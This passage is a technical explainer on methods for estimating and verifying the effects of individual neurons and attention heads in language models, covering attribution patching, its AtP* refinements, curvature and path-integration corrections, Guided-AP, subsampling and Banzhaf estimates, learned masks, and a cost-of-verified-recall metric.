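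The most significant false negatives that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median among nodes with any direct effect was 0.77. The first two, both neurons, are good evidence of cancellation, because their indirect effects must have had the opposite sign to their direct effects and been at least 81 and 92 per cent as large.

Cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain the third neuron, although Kramár and colleagues include its ratio among the high ones. Like every neuron before the final token, it has no direct effect, because its effects must pass through later attention layers to reach that token. Its effects along two indirect routes may have cancelled each other instead, and GradDrop can also separate those routes if they run through different layers. The ratio can't confirm or rule out this cancellation.

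### Many prompts, and edges

GradDrop is less useful when researchers estimate effects over a distribution of prompts, because whether AtP's errors nearly cancel the total effect depends closely on the particular pair of prompts. For example, if AtP overestimates the size of the −0.90 indirect effect by 10 per cent on one pair and underestimates it by 10 per cent on another, its estimates of the total effect are 0.01 and 0.19, which average to the true value of 0.10. AtP therefore misses a node only if its estimate is too small on most pairs.

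Saturation is less likely to average out. Prompts built from one template often give a head the same kind of token to attend to, so its softmax may be flat on all of them. For distributions, Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the QK fix without GradDrop for attention nodes, and plain AtP for neurons. They recommend the full AtP* for single prompt pairs. Leaving out GradDrop also saves a lot of compute, since its backward passes have to be repeated for every pair. On the 120 pairs of their name-completion task, these passes would take as much compute as 4,440 forward passes in Pythia-12B, even with the efficient implementation.

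GradDrop is also less necessary for scoring edges. The direct and indirect routes out of a node begin with different edges, and each edge has its own score, so a large positive effect along one route and a large negative effect along the other both show up in the scores. Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of their proposed version of AtP* for edges.

They keep the QK fix, although it takes more computation there. Many earlier components send input to the same query or key, and each one would change the attention weights differently, so the softmax has to be recomputed for every edge. On the seven-token Barcelona prompt, scoring an edge into a query or key therefore takes about four times as much computation. They also add a similar correction for edges into MLPs, where the receiving neuron's nonlinear function can be saturated too. This correction estimates the change in the neuron's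 input linearly, applies the nonlinear function exactly, and multiplies the resulting change by the derivative of the metric.

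## Correcting the estimates with curvature, path integration or a few exact measurements

The QK fix and GradDrop each repair one known cause of error in AtP. Researchers have also proposed more general corrections. Some add a curvature term to AtP's linear approximation, some average the gradient along the path from the original activation to the patched one, some change the rules of the backward pass, and one measures the error on a few nodes and uses it to correct the estimates for the rest. Verifying a node exactly takes one forward pass, so a correction is useful for screening only if it takes much less compute per node than that.

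### The error as curvature

AtP follows the tangent at the clean activation, so its error depends on how far the metric bends away from that tangent. Zhang and Wang split the error into two parts. Let δ = n(noise) − n(clean) be the change that the patch makes, and let g be the derivative of the metric at the clean activation. Then

I(n) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

The first term is the AtP estimate. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the node's activation, and δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope changes along the direction of the patch. Φ is the remainder.

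The remainder has a limit if the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along the patch. A fraction t of the way along, the Hessian then differs from its starting value by at most L₃t‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. Taylor's theorem multiplies this difference by (1 − t)‖δ‖² and integrates over t. Since the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6,

|Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6

Doubling the size of a patch multiplies the curvature term by four and the limit on the remainder by eight.

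Zhang and Wang's correction adds the curvature term to the AtP estimate without computing the full Hessian. One backward pass computes the gradient g, and a second differentiates the dot product g·δ to give the Hessian-vector product Hδ. Taking the dot product of Hδ with δ gives δᵀHδ.

For a large patch, the remainder can outweigh the curvature term. The multi-step version therefore divides the patch into K equal steps, recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each, and adds the K corrected estimates. The bound on each step's remainder is K³ times smaller and there are K steps, so the bound on the total falls by a factor of K².

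In the earlier three-neuron example, neurons A and C had AtP estimates of the same size but very different true effects. The correction separates them:

| Neuron | AtP | One step | Two steps | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.150 | +0.251 | +0.287 | +0.299 |
| C | −0.150 | −0.049 | −0.074 | −0.081 |

Going from one step to two cuts A's remaining error from 0.048 to 0.012, close to the fourfold reduction that the formula predicts.

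### Averaging the slope along the patch

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, uses only first derivatives. It multiplies δ by the average slope at several points between the clean and noise activations. With enough points, this gives I(n) exactly, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. It also handles saturation, because some of the points lie beyond the flat part of the curve.

Zhang and Wang compared the two approaches on the outputs of attention heads. They measured the average absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of the true effects.

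| Model and task | AtP | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps removed 82 per cent of AtP's error. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, because the patches were too large for a second-order approximation. Five steps reduced it to slightly below AtP's.

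In theory, finer steps should eventually reduce all these errors to zero. But on Pythia-410M, the error of integrated gradients rose from 17.26 per cent with 10 points to 18.47 per cent with 35. On the factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the two corrections agreed almost perfectly, but both differed from the exact effects by about 40 per cent. This suggests that part of the reported error comes from some difference in how the program computed the estimates and the exact effects, rather than from approximating a curve.

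Zhang and Wang's compute figures also need careful reading. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, while one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on their larger models. But by their own count, five-step correction and ten-point integrated gradients both need 10 backward passes per head and prompt, and they did run five-step correction on Llama.

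They attribute the gap to batching. Integrated gradients has to move each head separately along its path, whereas one pair of backward passes can give a curvature term for every head at once. On Pythia-410M, the curvature method took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for AtP.

However, batching changes what the curvature term measures. If the program multiplies the Hessian by the changes in all the heads together, the result for one head also includes its interactions with all the others. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that, on the name task in Qwen3-8B, the combined size of these interactions was a median of 5.8 times a head's own curvature for a set of 32 heads and 77 times for all 1,152. A batched correction could therefore consist mostly of interactions, which are not part of the effect of patching one head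 alone, and it is unclear whether the errors in the table would stay low with batching.

Computing the curvature of each node separately avoids this problem but takes longer than patching. On Zhang and colleagues' hardware, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches. Two of the three researchers also wrote the paper that proposed the curvature correction, so this unfavourable timing doesn't come from a rival group.

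Integrated gradients also has a batched version, which moves all the nodes from clean to noise together. It needs one forward and one backward pass per point for the whole model, but it measures each node's share of a joint change, not the effect of patching that node alone. *EAP-GP* is another method for handling saturation in edge scores. Zhang and Wang cite it as an improvement for finding circuits but didn't include it in their comparison.

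### Does the reliability score find false negatives?

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to predict which AtP estimates are wrong. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Î(n)|)

If the remainder is at most a fraction α of the curvature term, AtP's error relative to its estimate lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R. When R is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate.

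They propose to screen all nodes with AtP, flag those with a high score and correct only the flagged ones. This saves no computation on the one-step correction, because computing the score already gives the correction. The score can only help to decide which nodes to check with a more compute-intensive method, such as the multi-step correction or an exact patch.

Across 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of those with relative errors above 50 per cent. It flagged 40 per cent of all the estimates, and only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates had errors that large. If it also flagged 40 per cent of the neurons on the Barcelona prompt, a researcher would have about two million nodes to patch. In another experiment on Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged only 7 per cent, so the number of nodes to patch is hard to predict.

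The relative error can also be large when the missed effect is small. If AtP estimates 0.001 for a node whose true effect is 0.003, the error is twice the estimate, but the node is unimportant either way. The score also ignores the direction of the error. Neurons A and C in the example both score 0.68, but AtP underestimates A, which could make it a false negative, and overestimates C, which verification would reveal. Ranking nodes by their corrected estimates is more useful for the search, because these are 0.25 for A and 0.05 for C.

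The correction recovered the false negative described earlier, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2. It raised the head's estimate from 0.17 to 0.40, about half the true effect, and moved it from rank 27 to rank 12, so a researcher verifying the top 20 heads would now find it. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. The overall ranking barely changed, and Kendall's τ stayed at 0.57.

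One step isn't enough for saturated attention, because the curve is so flat that its second derivative is tiny too. In the earlier example, where a softmax input is lowered by 10, the weight on "Barcelona" falls by 0.956. One step raises the estimate of that fall only from 0.010 to 0.060, while five steps give 0.99.

If the rest of the model were linear, this patch would have a reliability score of about 5, which is high enough to flag the node. But when the softmax is saturated, the score is roughly half the change in the input, so a threshold of 0.3 would also flag a patch that changed the input by only 0.6 and hardly affected the weight.

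Zhang and Wang criticise AtP* for using only local curvature, meaning the curvature of the patched component itself, but AtP* doesn't use the quantity they tested. They tested the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, which had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network (r = 0.04) and gave errors above 750 per cent when used as a correction. AtP* instead recomputes the softmax in its QK fix and uses GradDrop to deal with cancellation in the layers downstream.

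They left AtP* out of their main comparison because it works with nodes of a different size. They tested it only on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, using their own version. The error on attention heads was 4.4 per cent for AtP, 2.9 per cent for AtP* and 1.0 per cent for the one-step correction. But the nodes were head outputs, which the QK fix leaves unchanged, and their description of GradDrop doesn't match the method Kramár and colleagues published. So we can't tell from their experiments which method does better on queries and keys, where Kramár and colleagues found many of AtP's false negatives.

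The limit on the remainder depends on L₃, which Zhang and Wang estimated by computing Hessian-vector products at three points along each patch. This method can miss the place where the curvature changes fastest. With these estimates, the limit held for 82 per cent of the combinations of head and prompt in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the failures in GPT-2 were in its first layer. The limit can help to diagnose errors, but it fails too often with these estimates to guarantee that the unverified nodes are unimportant.

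### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Two other methods take about as much compute as AtP because they only change how the backward pass calculates derivatives. Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the derivatives with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Like Nanda's proposal, it treats the denominator of each layer normalisation as a constant. It also replaces the tangent to an MLP's activation function with the straight line from the origin through the current point. This line is exact if the patch sets the function's input to zero, however curved the function is in between.

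On 100 pairs of name prompts, RelP raised the correlation with exact patching for the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers from 0.006 to 0.956. The gain was much smaller in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where the correlation rose from 0.471 to 0.622. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made these comparisons on the residual stream and the outputs of whole layers, which are few enough to patch exhaustively. They didn't compare RelP with exact patching for single neurons, where a fast estimate would help a search most.

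Edin and colleagues' GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) computes the softmax derivatives at a higher temperature, freezes the normalisation denominators, and halves the derivative wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. In their example of halving, the input X is 3, the query is 4X and the key is 5X. The product is 180, so setting X to zero changes it by 180. The derivative predicts a change of 360 because it counts the input once through the query and once through the key. Halving gives the right answer here, but the ordinary derivative is better for a small patch. If X falls only to 2.9, the product changes by 11.8, and the estimates are 12 without halving and 6 with it.

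GIM is designed to estimate what happens when several components change together, and Edin and colleagues report that it achieves state-of-the-art results on a benchmark for finding circuits. It is less suited to estimating the effects of single nodes. In Zhang and Wang's main comparison, GIM had a larger error than AtP on 12 of 13 tasks. On the name task in GPT-2, its error was 54.71 per cent, compared with 18.07 per cent for AtP. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether the target is c(n) or a joint effect.

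### Learning the error from exact measurements

An exact patch gives a node's true effect and also shows the error in AtP's estimate for that node. Guided-AP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses that error to correct the estimates for unpatched nodes.

On a single prompt, AtP's errors on many nodes have the same sign, and the method uses this to correct the estimates. In the main experiments, it uses 256 exact patches on each layer. It sorts the neurons by the size of their AtP estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and patches eight random neurons from each. It then corrects every unpatched neuron's estimate by adding the median error of these 64 neurons. It uses the other 192 patches to verify the neurons with the largest estimates.

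Compared with a search that used the same running time for verification alone, this reduced the mean absolute error in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, with 14,336 neurons each, by 17 per cent on the name task, 26 per cent on factual prompts and 20 per cent on subject-verb agreement. The reductions were between 14 and 18 per cent in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, where 256 patches cover 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer.

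The random sample is essential. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings, because those neurons weren't representative of the rest. Part of the gain may come from correcting rounding errors. When they recalculated the last step of the exact effects at higher numerical precision, the gain shrank to between 10 and 23 per cent on Gemma-2-9B and to 4 per cent in the weakest case on Qwen3-14B.

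They compared several corrections on 30 prompts per task in Gemma-2-9B. Each error below is the sum of the absolute errors as a percentage of the sum of the absolute effects, and times are in seconds per layer.

| Method | Error, names | Time, names | Error, facts | Time, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtP alone | 1.47 | 0.29 | 1.83 | 0.28 |
| AtP, then verification | 1.29 | 2.61 | 1.73 | 1.29 |
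| AtP*, then verification | 1.29 | 3.46 | 1.72 | 2.69 |
| One-step curvature on 256 neurons | 1.32 | 18.69 | 1.76 | 18.70 |
| Integrated gradients on 256 neurons, 8 points | 1.31 | 147.10 | 1.76 | 146.56 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95 | 2.69 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| Patching every neuron | 0 | 125.24 | 0 | 53.43 |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons with curvature took at least seven times as long as AtP with verification and left a larger error. Integrated gradients took longer on those 256 neurons than exact patching did on the whole layer. So at least for single neurons, a researcher with time for either correction would do better to use exact patching.

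AtP* barely improved on AtP here, but this was not a hard test for either method. The QK fix doesn't apply to neurons, and AtP's total error was already below 2 per cent, so GradDrop had little to correct.

The second form of Guided-AP corrects AtP estimates averaged over many prompts of the same task. It relies on AtP's tendency to make similar errors on the same node across those prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts and calculated AtP's average error for each measured head. They then used that error to correct the head's average AtP estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual prompts, the correction reduced the error of these average estimates by 75 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 79 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

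The same procedure increased the error by 52 per cent on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. The procedure selected measurements by the size of the AtP estimate, so it measured many heads only on prompts where their estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical.

### Why a lower average error may not find the missing node

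Guided-AP greatly reduced the average error but was not clearly better at finding the top nodes. On single prompts, both Guided-AP and plain verification found nearly all of the ten largest effects. For averages over many prompts, Zhang and colleagues found no reliable gain in top-ten recall. They also used learned errors to choose which heads to verify. One version of this, trained on curvature instead of exact measurements, reduced the average error by 11 per cent, but recall fell from 99.2 to 97.0 per cent.

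The reason is that the average counts every node equally, and nearly all nodes are unimportant. Suppose AtP underestimates the effects of 14,000 minor neurons by 0.001 each and gives an estimate of zero to one neuron whose true effect is 0.5. The errors add up to 14.5. Adding 0.001 to every estimate removes the errors on all the minor neurons and reduces the total to 0.499, a 97 per cent improvement. But the important neuron is no easier to find, because every estimate rose by the same amount and the ranking is unchanged.

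Adding the same number to every estimate can't change the order of the signed estimates. It can change the order of their absolute values, since adding a positive number moves positive estimates away from zero and negative ones towards it. But that change depends only on each estimate's sign and size, so it can't be used to identify which neurons AtP got badly wrong.

Corrections for individual heads could do this, but only for heads that the researcher has measured. On factual prompts, the 1,600 measurements covered 13 per cent of the heads in Qwen3-8B and 18 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Because the method measured the heads with the largest AtP estimates first, a head that AtP ranked low on every prompt would never get a correction. The random sample in the single-prompt version doesn't have this bias, but with 64 patches in a layer of 14,336 neurons, each neuron has only a 0.4 per cent chance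 of being selected.

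## Searching by patching many nodes at once

Exact patching patches one node per run, so it needs a forward pass for every node. A run can patch a thousand nodes just as easily, and the result then carries some information about all of them. Kramár and colleagues tested three search methods that use this, called Blocks, Hierarchical and Subsampling. None of them uses gradients, so they avoid the errors of a linear approximation to the model. But they work well only if the effect of patching several nodes together is roughly the sum of their separate effects.

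### When effects add up

The effect I(η) of a set of nodes η is the change in the metric when one run patches all of them together. Additivity is the assumption that this equals the sum of the separate effects:

I(η) ≈ Σ over n in η of I(n)

The three neurons in the earlier example show one way this can fail. Patching A lowers z, the logit difference, by 1.5, and patching C raises it by 1.5, so patching both leaves z and the metric unchanged. But their separate effects on the metric are +0.30 and −0.08, which add up to +0.22. The interaction between two nodes is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. Here it is −0.22, and it comes entirely from the final softmax.

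Interactions also arise when one patched node feeds into another. Suppose neuron D affects the metric only by changing neuron E, and patching each alone changes the metric by +0.4 and +0.6 respectively. Patching both changes it by +0.6, because the patch overwrites E regardless of D's value. The interaction is −0.4, the difference between this joint effect and the +1.0 sum of the separate effects.

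### Blocks and groups of blocks

Blocks assigns the nodes at random to groups of a fixed size and patches each group once. It then patches the nodes in the group with the largest absolute effect one at a time, and moves on to the next group until the compute budget runs out. Whether node effects are additive only affects the order of the search, and the effects Blocks reports for individual nodes are exact.

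In an ideal case, only one of a million nodes has any effect. With blocks of 1,000 nodes, the search patches each of the 1,000 blocks, finds the one with a non-zero effect, and then patches each of the 1,000 nodes inside it. That takes 2,000 runs instead of a million. For N nodes and blocks of size B, the total is N/B + B runs, which is smallest when B is the square root of N.

The Hierarchical method groups the blocks into larger blocks, and those into larger ones again. If each block splits into three, the search patches three sub-blocks at every level and continues into the one with an effect. A million nodes need about 12.6 levels, so the search takes about 38 runs. Splitting into two or four would take about 40. In practice, several blocks have some effect, so the program keeps a queue of unexplored blocks, ordered by the measured effects of the larger blocks they came from. If one branch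 has little effect, the search can return to another.

Both methods lose much of this advantage when the other nodes have small effects of mixed sign. Suppose the important node has an effect of +0.5 and each of the others has an effect of either +0.02 or −0.02, at random. Even if additivity holds exactly, the total of the small effects in a block of 1,000 nodes has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √1,000, or about 0.63, which is larger than the important node's effect.

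If the small effects in the important node's own block happen to cancel, its block has a total of 0.5. About 43 per cent of the other blocks have larger totals by chance, so the search opens about 430 blocks before it reaches the right one. Smaller blocks take more runs to survey but hide the important node less:

| Block size | Runs if all other effects are zero | Runs if they are ±0.02 |
|---|---|---|
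| 20 | 50,020 | 50,020 |
| 60 | 16,727 | about 18,000 |
| 250 | 4,250 | about 118,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | about 431,000 |

The best block size in the table falls from 1,000 to 60, and the saving over exhaustive patching falls from 500-fold to about 55-fold. Kramár and colleagues tried block sizes of 2, 6, 20, 60 and 250.

This problem is worse for Hierarchical because its largest blocks are much bigger. Kramár and colleagues used three-way splits and between 2 and 12 levels. With 12 levels, a top-level block contains 531,441 nodes, about a tenth of the neuron nodes on the Barcelona prompt. The sum of the small effects in a block that size would have a standard deviation of 14.6, so an effect of 0.5 would do almost nothing to guide the search at the first few splits.

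Fixed groups can also hide strong nodes from the search. If a node with an effect of +0.5 shares a group with one of −0.5, the group's total is zero and the search tests its individual nodes last. Repeating the search with the same groups gives the same result.

### Subsampling

Subsampling draws a new random set of nodes for every run, so no two nodes always appear together. Each run has four steps:

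1. Draw a pair of prompts from the distribution, or use the same pair every time if there is only one.
2. Put each node into the set independently with probability p.
3. Patch the whole set in one forward pass and record its effect, i.
4. For every node in the set, add 1 to its "with" count, i to its "with" sum and i² to its "with" sum of squares. For every other node, make the same additions to its "without" totals.

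After m runs, the estimate for node n is the difference between two averages:

Î(n) = (mean effect of the sets with n) − (mean effect of the sets without n)

The program ranks the nodes for verification by the absolute value of this estimate. It uses the sums of squares only to compute the standard deviations for a confidence bound on the unverified nodes. The variance is (sum of squares − count × mean²)/(count − 1), but the pseudocode that Kramár and colleagues published omits the count in front of mean², which makes the standard deviation too large.

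Every run adds data about every node, because it updates either the node's "with" average or its "without" average. With p = 0.01 and 10,000 runs, each node is in about 100 sets and absent from about 9,900. Patching one node per run would measure only 10,000 of the five million neuron nodes on the Barcelona prompt in the same number of runs.

If additivity holds, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average. A set without n has an expected effect of p times the sum of all the other nodes' effects. A set with n has the same expected effect plus I(n), since including n doesn't change the chance of including any other node. The difference is I(n). However, the absolute value of the estimate is biased upwards, because random error gives even a node with no effect a positive score.

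The random error comes from the other nodes in each set. For a single prompt pair, additivity gives a standard error of about

√(Σ over n′ ≠ n of I(n′)² / m)

The probability p cancels out of this formula. A larger p puts n into more sets, but it also makes the effects of the sets more variable.

In the example with a million nodes, the squared effects sum to about 400, so 15,000 runs give a standard error of 0.16. The important node's effect of 0.5 is about three standard errors from zero, but about 2,200 other nodes get larger estimates by chance. Checking nodes one at a time, from the largest estimate down to the important node, brings the total to about 17,000 runs, roughly as many as Blocks takes at the best size in the table. Random sets are therefore not much more efficient than Blocks in this example with a single prompt pair.

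Subsampling's main advantage over Blocks and Hierarchical is on a distribution of prompts. Blocks and Hierarchical have to patch each block on every prompt pair, which multiplies the number of runs by 120 on the name-completion task of Kramár and colleagues. Subsampling draws a different pair for each run and averages over nodes and prompts at the same time. But it averages signed effects, so positive and negative effects on different pairs can cancel.

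Kramár and colleagues also tested Iterative, a search method that works on a distribution of prompt pairs and doesn't use additivity. In each round, it patches each unverified node on one new prompt pair, ranks the nodes by their average absolute effect so far, and fully measures the highest-ranked ones. It finds a node early if the node's effect shows up on many of the pairs.

The AtP* paper suggests considering methods that patch many nodes at once when the nodes are whole layers, for which attribution patching (AtP) may be inaccurate, and the prompt is so long that patching every node individually is too slow. It recommends Blocks for a single prompt pair, because the results are easy to understand, and Subsampling for a distribution of prompt pairs.

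### How interactions bias the estimate

To see what happens when additivity fails, Kramár and colleagues add a term σ for the interaction between each pair of patched nodes:

I(η) = Σ over nodes in η of I(n) + Σ over pairs in η of σ(n, n′)

Interactions between two other nodes are equally likely to occur in sets with and without n, so they cancel from the difference. The interactions of n itself occur only in sets that contain it, and each partner is present with probability p. The expected estimate is therefore

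E[Î(n)] = I(n) + p × Σ over n′ ≠ n of σ(n, n′)

In the three-neuron example, A has an interaction of −0.218 with C and +0.049 with B, for a total of −0.169. These are the expected estimates for A, including a small three-way interaction:

| Probability p | Expected estimate for A |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.206 |
| 0.1 | 0.282 |
| 0.03 | 0.294 |
| 0.01 | 0.297 |
| Patching A alone | 0.299 |

With millions of nodes, even tiny interactions can matter. If the interactions of one neuron with the other 5.16 million neuron nodes on the Barcelona prompt averaged −0.00001, they would sum to −51.6. At p = 0.01, the bias would be −0.52, enough to hide a true effect of +0.5. More runs would reduce the random error but not this bias. Interactions of mixed sign would cause less bias because they partly cancel.

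Kramár and colleagues chose between p = 0.01 and p = 0.03, after finding early on that larger values consistently did worse. The bias formula would explain this, but they didn't test that explanation. Even at 0.01, each run patches about 51,600 neurons on the Barcelona prompt, far more than any of their fixed-size blocks contained. They didn't explore smaller values, which should reduce the bias but would put each node in fewer sets. With p = 0.0001 and 10,000 runs, a node would appear in only one set on average, and more than a third of the nodes would appear in none.

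### The Banzhaf value

At p = 0.5, Subsampling estimates the Banzhaf value from cooperative game theory, the study of how to divide credit among players who produce a joint result. A player's Banzhaf value is the average change in a group's score when the player joins, counting every possible group of the other players equally. Here, the nodes are the players and the patched set is the group.

*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) used this difference of averages to value training examples, scoring each set by the accuracy of a model trained on it. A simpler method compares each sampled set with and without one example, which yields information about that example only. Reusing every run for every example reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of n, the number of examples. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the number of runs needed to estimate all n values to within ε, with probability 1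 − δ, grows in proportion to log(n/δ)/ε². Going from a million examples to a billion therefore increases the number of runs by less than half. This guarantee doesn't directly cover Subsampling as Kramár and colleagues use it, because p is much smaller and the negative log probability has no upper limit.

The weighted Banzhaf value includes each of the other players with probability p, and *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) notes that p = 0.5 gives the ordinary Banzhaf value. Subsampling estimates the weighted value for the p it uses. According to a formula in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), a joint effect that needs s players has weight p^(s−1) in each of those players' values. Pairwise interactions are therefore weighted by p, which matches the bias above, and three-way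 interactions are weighted by p². For neuron A at p = 0.5, the three-way interaction of −0.033 contributes −0.008.

Whether this contribution is an error depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Wang and Jia want a value that reflects an example's role in many different sets, partly because training is random. When they retrained the same image classifier several times, the rankings from removing one example at a time had an average correlation of about 0.001 between runs, compared with 0.856 for Banzhaf values. That argument doesn't apply to patching a trained model, which gives the same result each time apart from rounding. If the researcher wants to measure c(n), the effect of patching one node alone, the interactions are a bias.

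### Regression on random ablations

A researcher can also fit a linear regression that predicts the effect of patching each random set from the nodes in it. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) calls its version COAR (component attribution via regression). The researchers ablate a random fraction of a model's components by setting their parameters to zero, record the output, and repeat. The regression then gives each component a score, and the sum of the scores predicts the effect of removing several components together.

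| Image classifier | Components | Share ablated per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision Transformer | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |

In all three models, ablating every component separately would have taken fewer runs. Regression accounts for the other components in each set, so it could recover all the effects without random error if additivity held exactly. But it needs at least as many runs as there are unknown scores. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024), which estimates Banzhaf values by a similar regression, proves an accuracy guarantee for a number of runs that grows slightly faster than the number of players. The difference of averages has more random error but still works with far fewer runs than nodes, so it is more practical for screening millions of neurons.

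In return, COAR predicts joint effects better than adding up the exact effects of ablating each component alone. On new random ablations of 5 per cent of ResNet-50, COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs, compared with 0.34 for the sums. This is direct evidence that separate effects don't add up well in that model, even though COAR's scores, which are also additive, predict joint ablations fairly well. COAR's predictions also got worse as more components were ablated. For ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 with 10 per cent ablated to 0.68 with 15 per cent.

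Shah and colleagues also report predictive scores for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2. But they set parameters to zero, which is a different intervention from inserting activations from a noise prompt, so we can't infer from their results how additive the effects of activation patches are.

### Learned masks

Instead of scoring nodes from random sets, a program can use gradient descent to search for a good set directly. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, give each node a mask m between 0 and 1, which mixes its clean and noise activations:

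activation = m × clean + (1 − m) × noise

At m = 1 the node keeps its clean value, and at m = 0 it is fully patched. The program adjusts all the masks together to minimise a loss. The loss includes the KL divergence between the predictions of the masked and the original model, and a penalty when the logit of the correct answer doesn't exceed that of a wrong answer by a set margin. It also includes a penalty on the expected number of nodes with non-zero masks, which favours a small circuit.

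During training, the program samples the masks from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1 but still lets gradients pass through. After training, it rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Whole attention and MLP blocks, attention heads and single neurons all have their own masks, and removing a block also removes everything inside it.

Haider and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and compared it with Edge Pruning, an earlier method that learns masks for the edges between components. The tasks were completing names, choosing a pronoun to match a name, and predicting a year that comes after the one in the prompt.

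| Task | Heads removed | First-layer MLP neurons removed | KL divergence | KL divergence, Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 76.4% | 73.6% | 0.466 | 0.169 |
| Pronouns | 77.8% | 91.1% | 0.337 | 0.070 |
| Years | 93.8% | 90.9% | 0.048 | 0.044 |

Edge Pruning removed no MLP neurons on any of these tasks, and its accuracy was similar on all three. But on names and pronouns, its larger circuits matched the original model's predictions more closely than the more heavily pruned circuits did.

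The node masks used 3 to 11 times less GPU memory than the earlier methods, because the program doesn't have to store what each earlier component contributes to each later one. Haider and colleagues could therefore run the search on Llama 3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU.

Learning masks still requires repeated backward passes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is also a non-convex problem, so gradient descent may settle on a set that isn't the best one. The paper's alternative, CircuitLasso, records activations on many prompts and uses a sparse regression to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components. This needs only forward passes, but because it does no patching, it maps which components depend on one another without measuring the effect of changing any of them.

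Learned masks don't assume additivity, because the program always evaluates the removed nodes together. For the same reason, a node whose mask is zero can still have a large c(n). Patching neurons A and C together leaves the metric unchanged, so the penalty on the number of nodes pushes both of their masks towards zero, even though patching A alone has an effect of 0.30. Verifying only the nodes that the masks retain would miss A.

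## Which method finds the top nodes at the lowest cost

A method with very fast estimates can still be slow overall if it ranks an important node low, because verification then takes longer to reach it. Kramár and colleagues therefore compare methods by the total number of forward passes needed to find and verify the top nodes.

### The cost of verified recall

The cost of verified recall is the number of forward passes it takes to verify all K nodes with the largest true effects. Let E be the compute for the estimates, in forward passes, and let r(n) be the position of node n in the estimated ranking. Then

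Cost(K) = E + max r(n), over the K nodes with the largest true effects

The formula uses the maximum because the researcher works down the list until they have found all K nodes. The lowest possible cost is K, which occurs when the ranking is perfect and takes no compute to produce. Calculating the cost requires knowing the true effect of every node, so this measure is suited to testing methods on cases small enough for exhaustive patching.

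Suppose two methods rank the same nodes. Method X, like AtP, needs 4 forward passes for its estimates, and it puts the five most important nodes at positions 1, 2, 3, 300 and 4. Method Y needs 41, as an efficient version of AtP* does on the neurons of Pythia-12B, and it puts them at positions 2, 1, 5, 8 and 4.

| K | Lowest possible cost | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 43 |
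| 2 | 2 | 6 | 43 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 46 |
| 4 | 4 | 304 | 49 |
| 5 | 5 | 304 | 49 |

Method X finds the top three nodes much faster than Y. But its estimate for the fourth node is a false negative, so it takes six times as many passes as Y to find the top four.

To compare methods across many settings, Kramár and colleagues reduce each cost curve to one number, the relative cost. It is a weighted geometric mean of Cost(K)/K:

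relative cost = exp( Σ (1/K) log(Cost(K)/K) / Σ (1/K) )

A perfect ordering that uses no passes for estimation scores 1. The geometric mean keeps the largest pass counts from dominating, since counts can range from a few to millions. The weights of 1/K give each order of magnitude similar importance, so the values of K from 10 to 99 together count about as much as those from 100 to 999.

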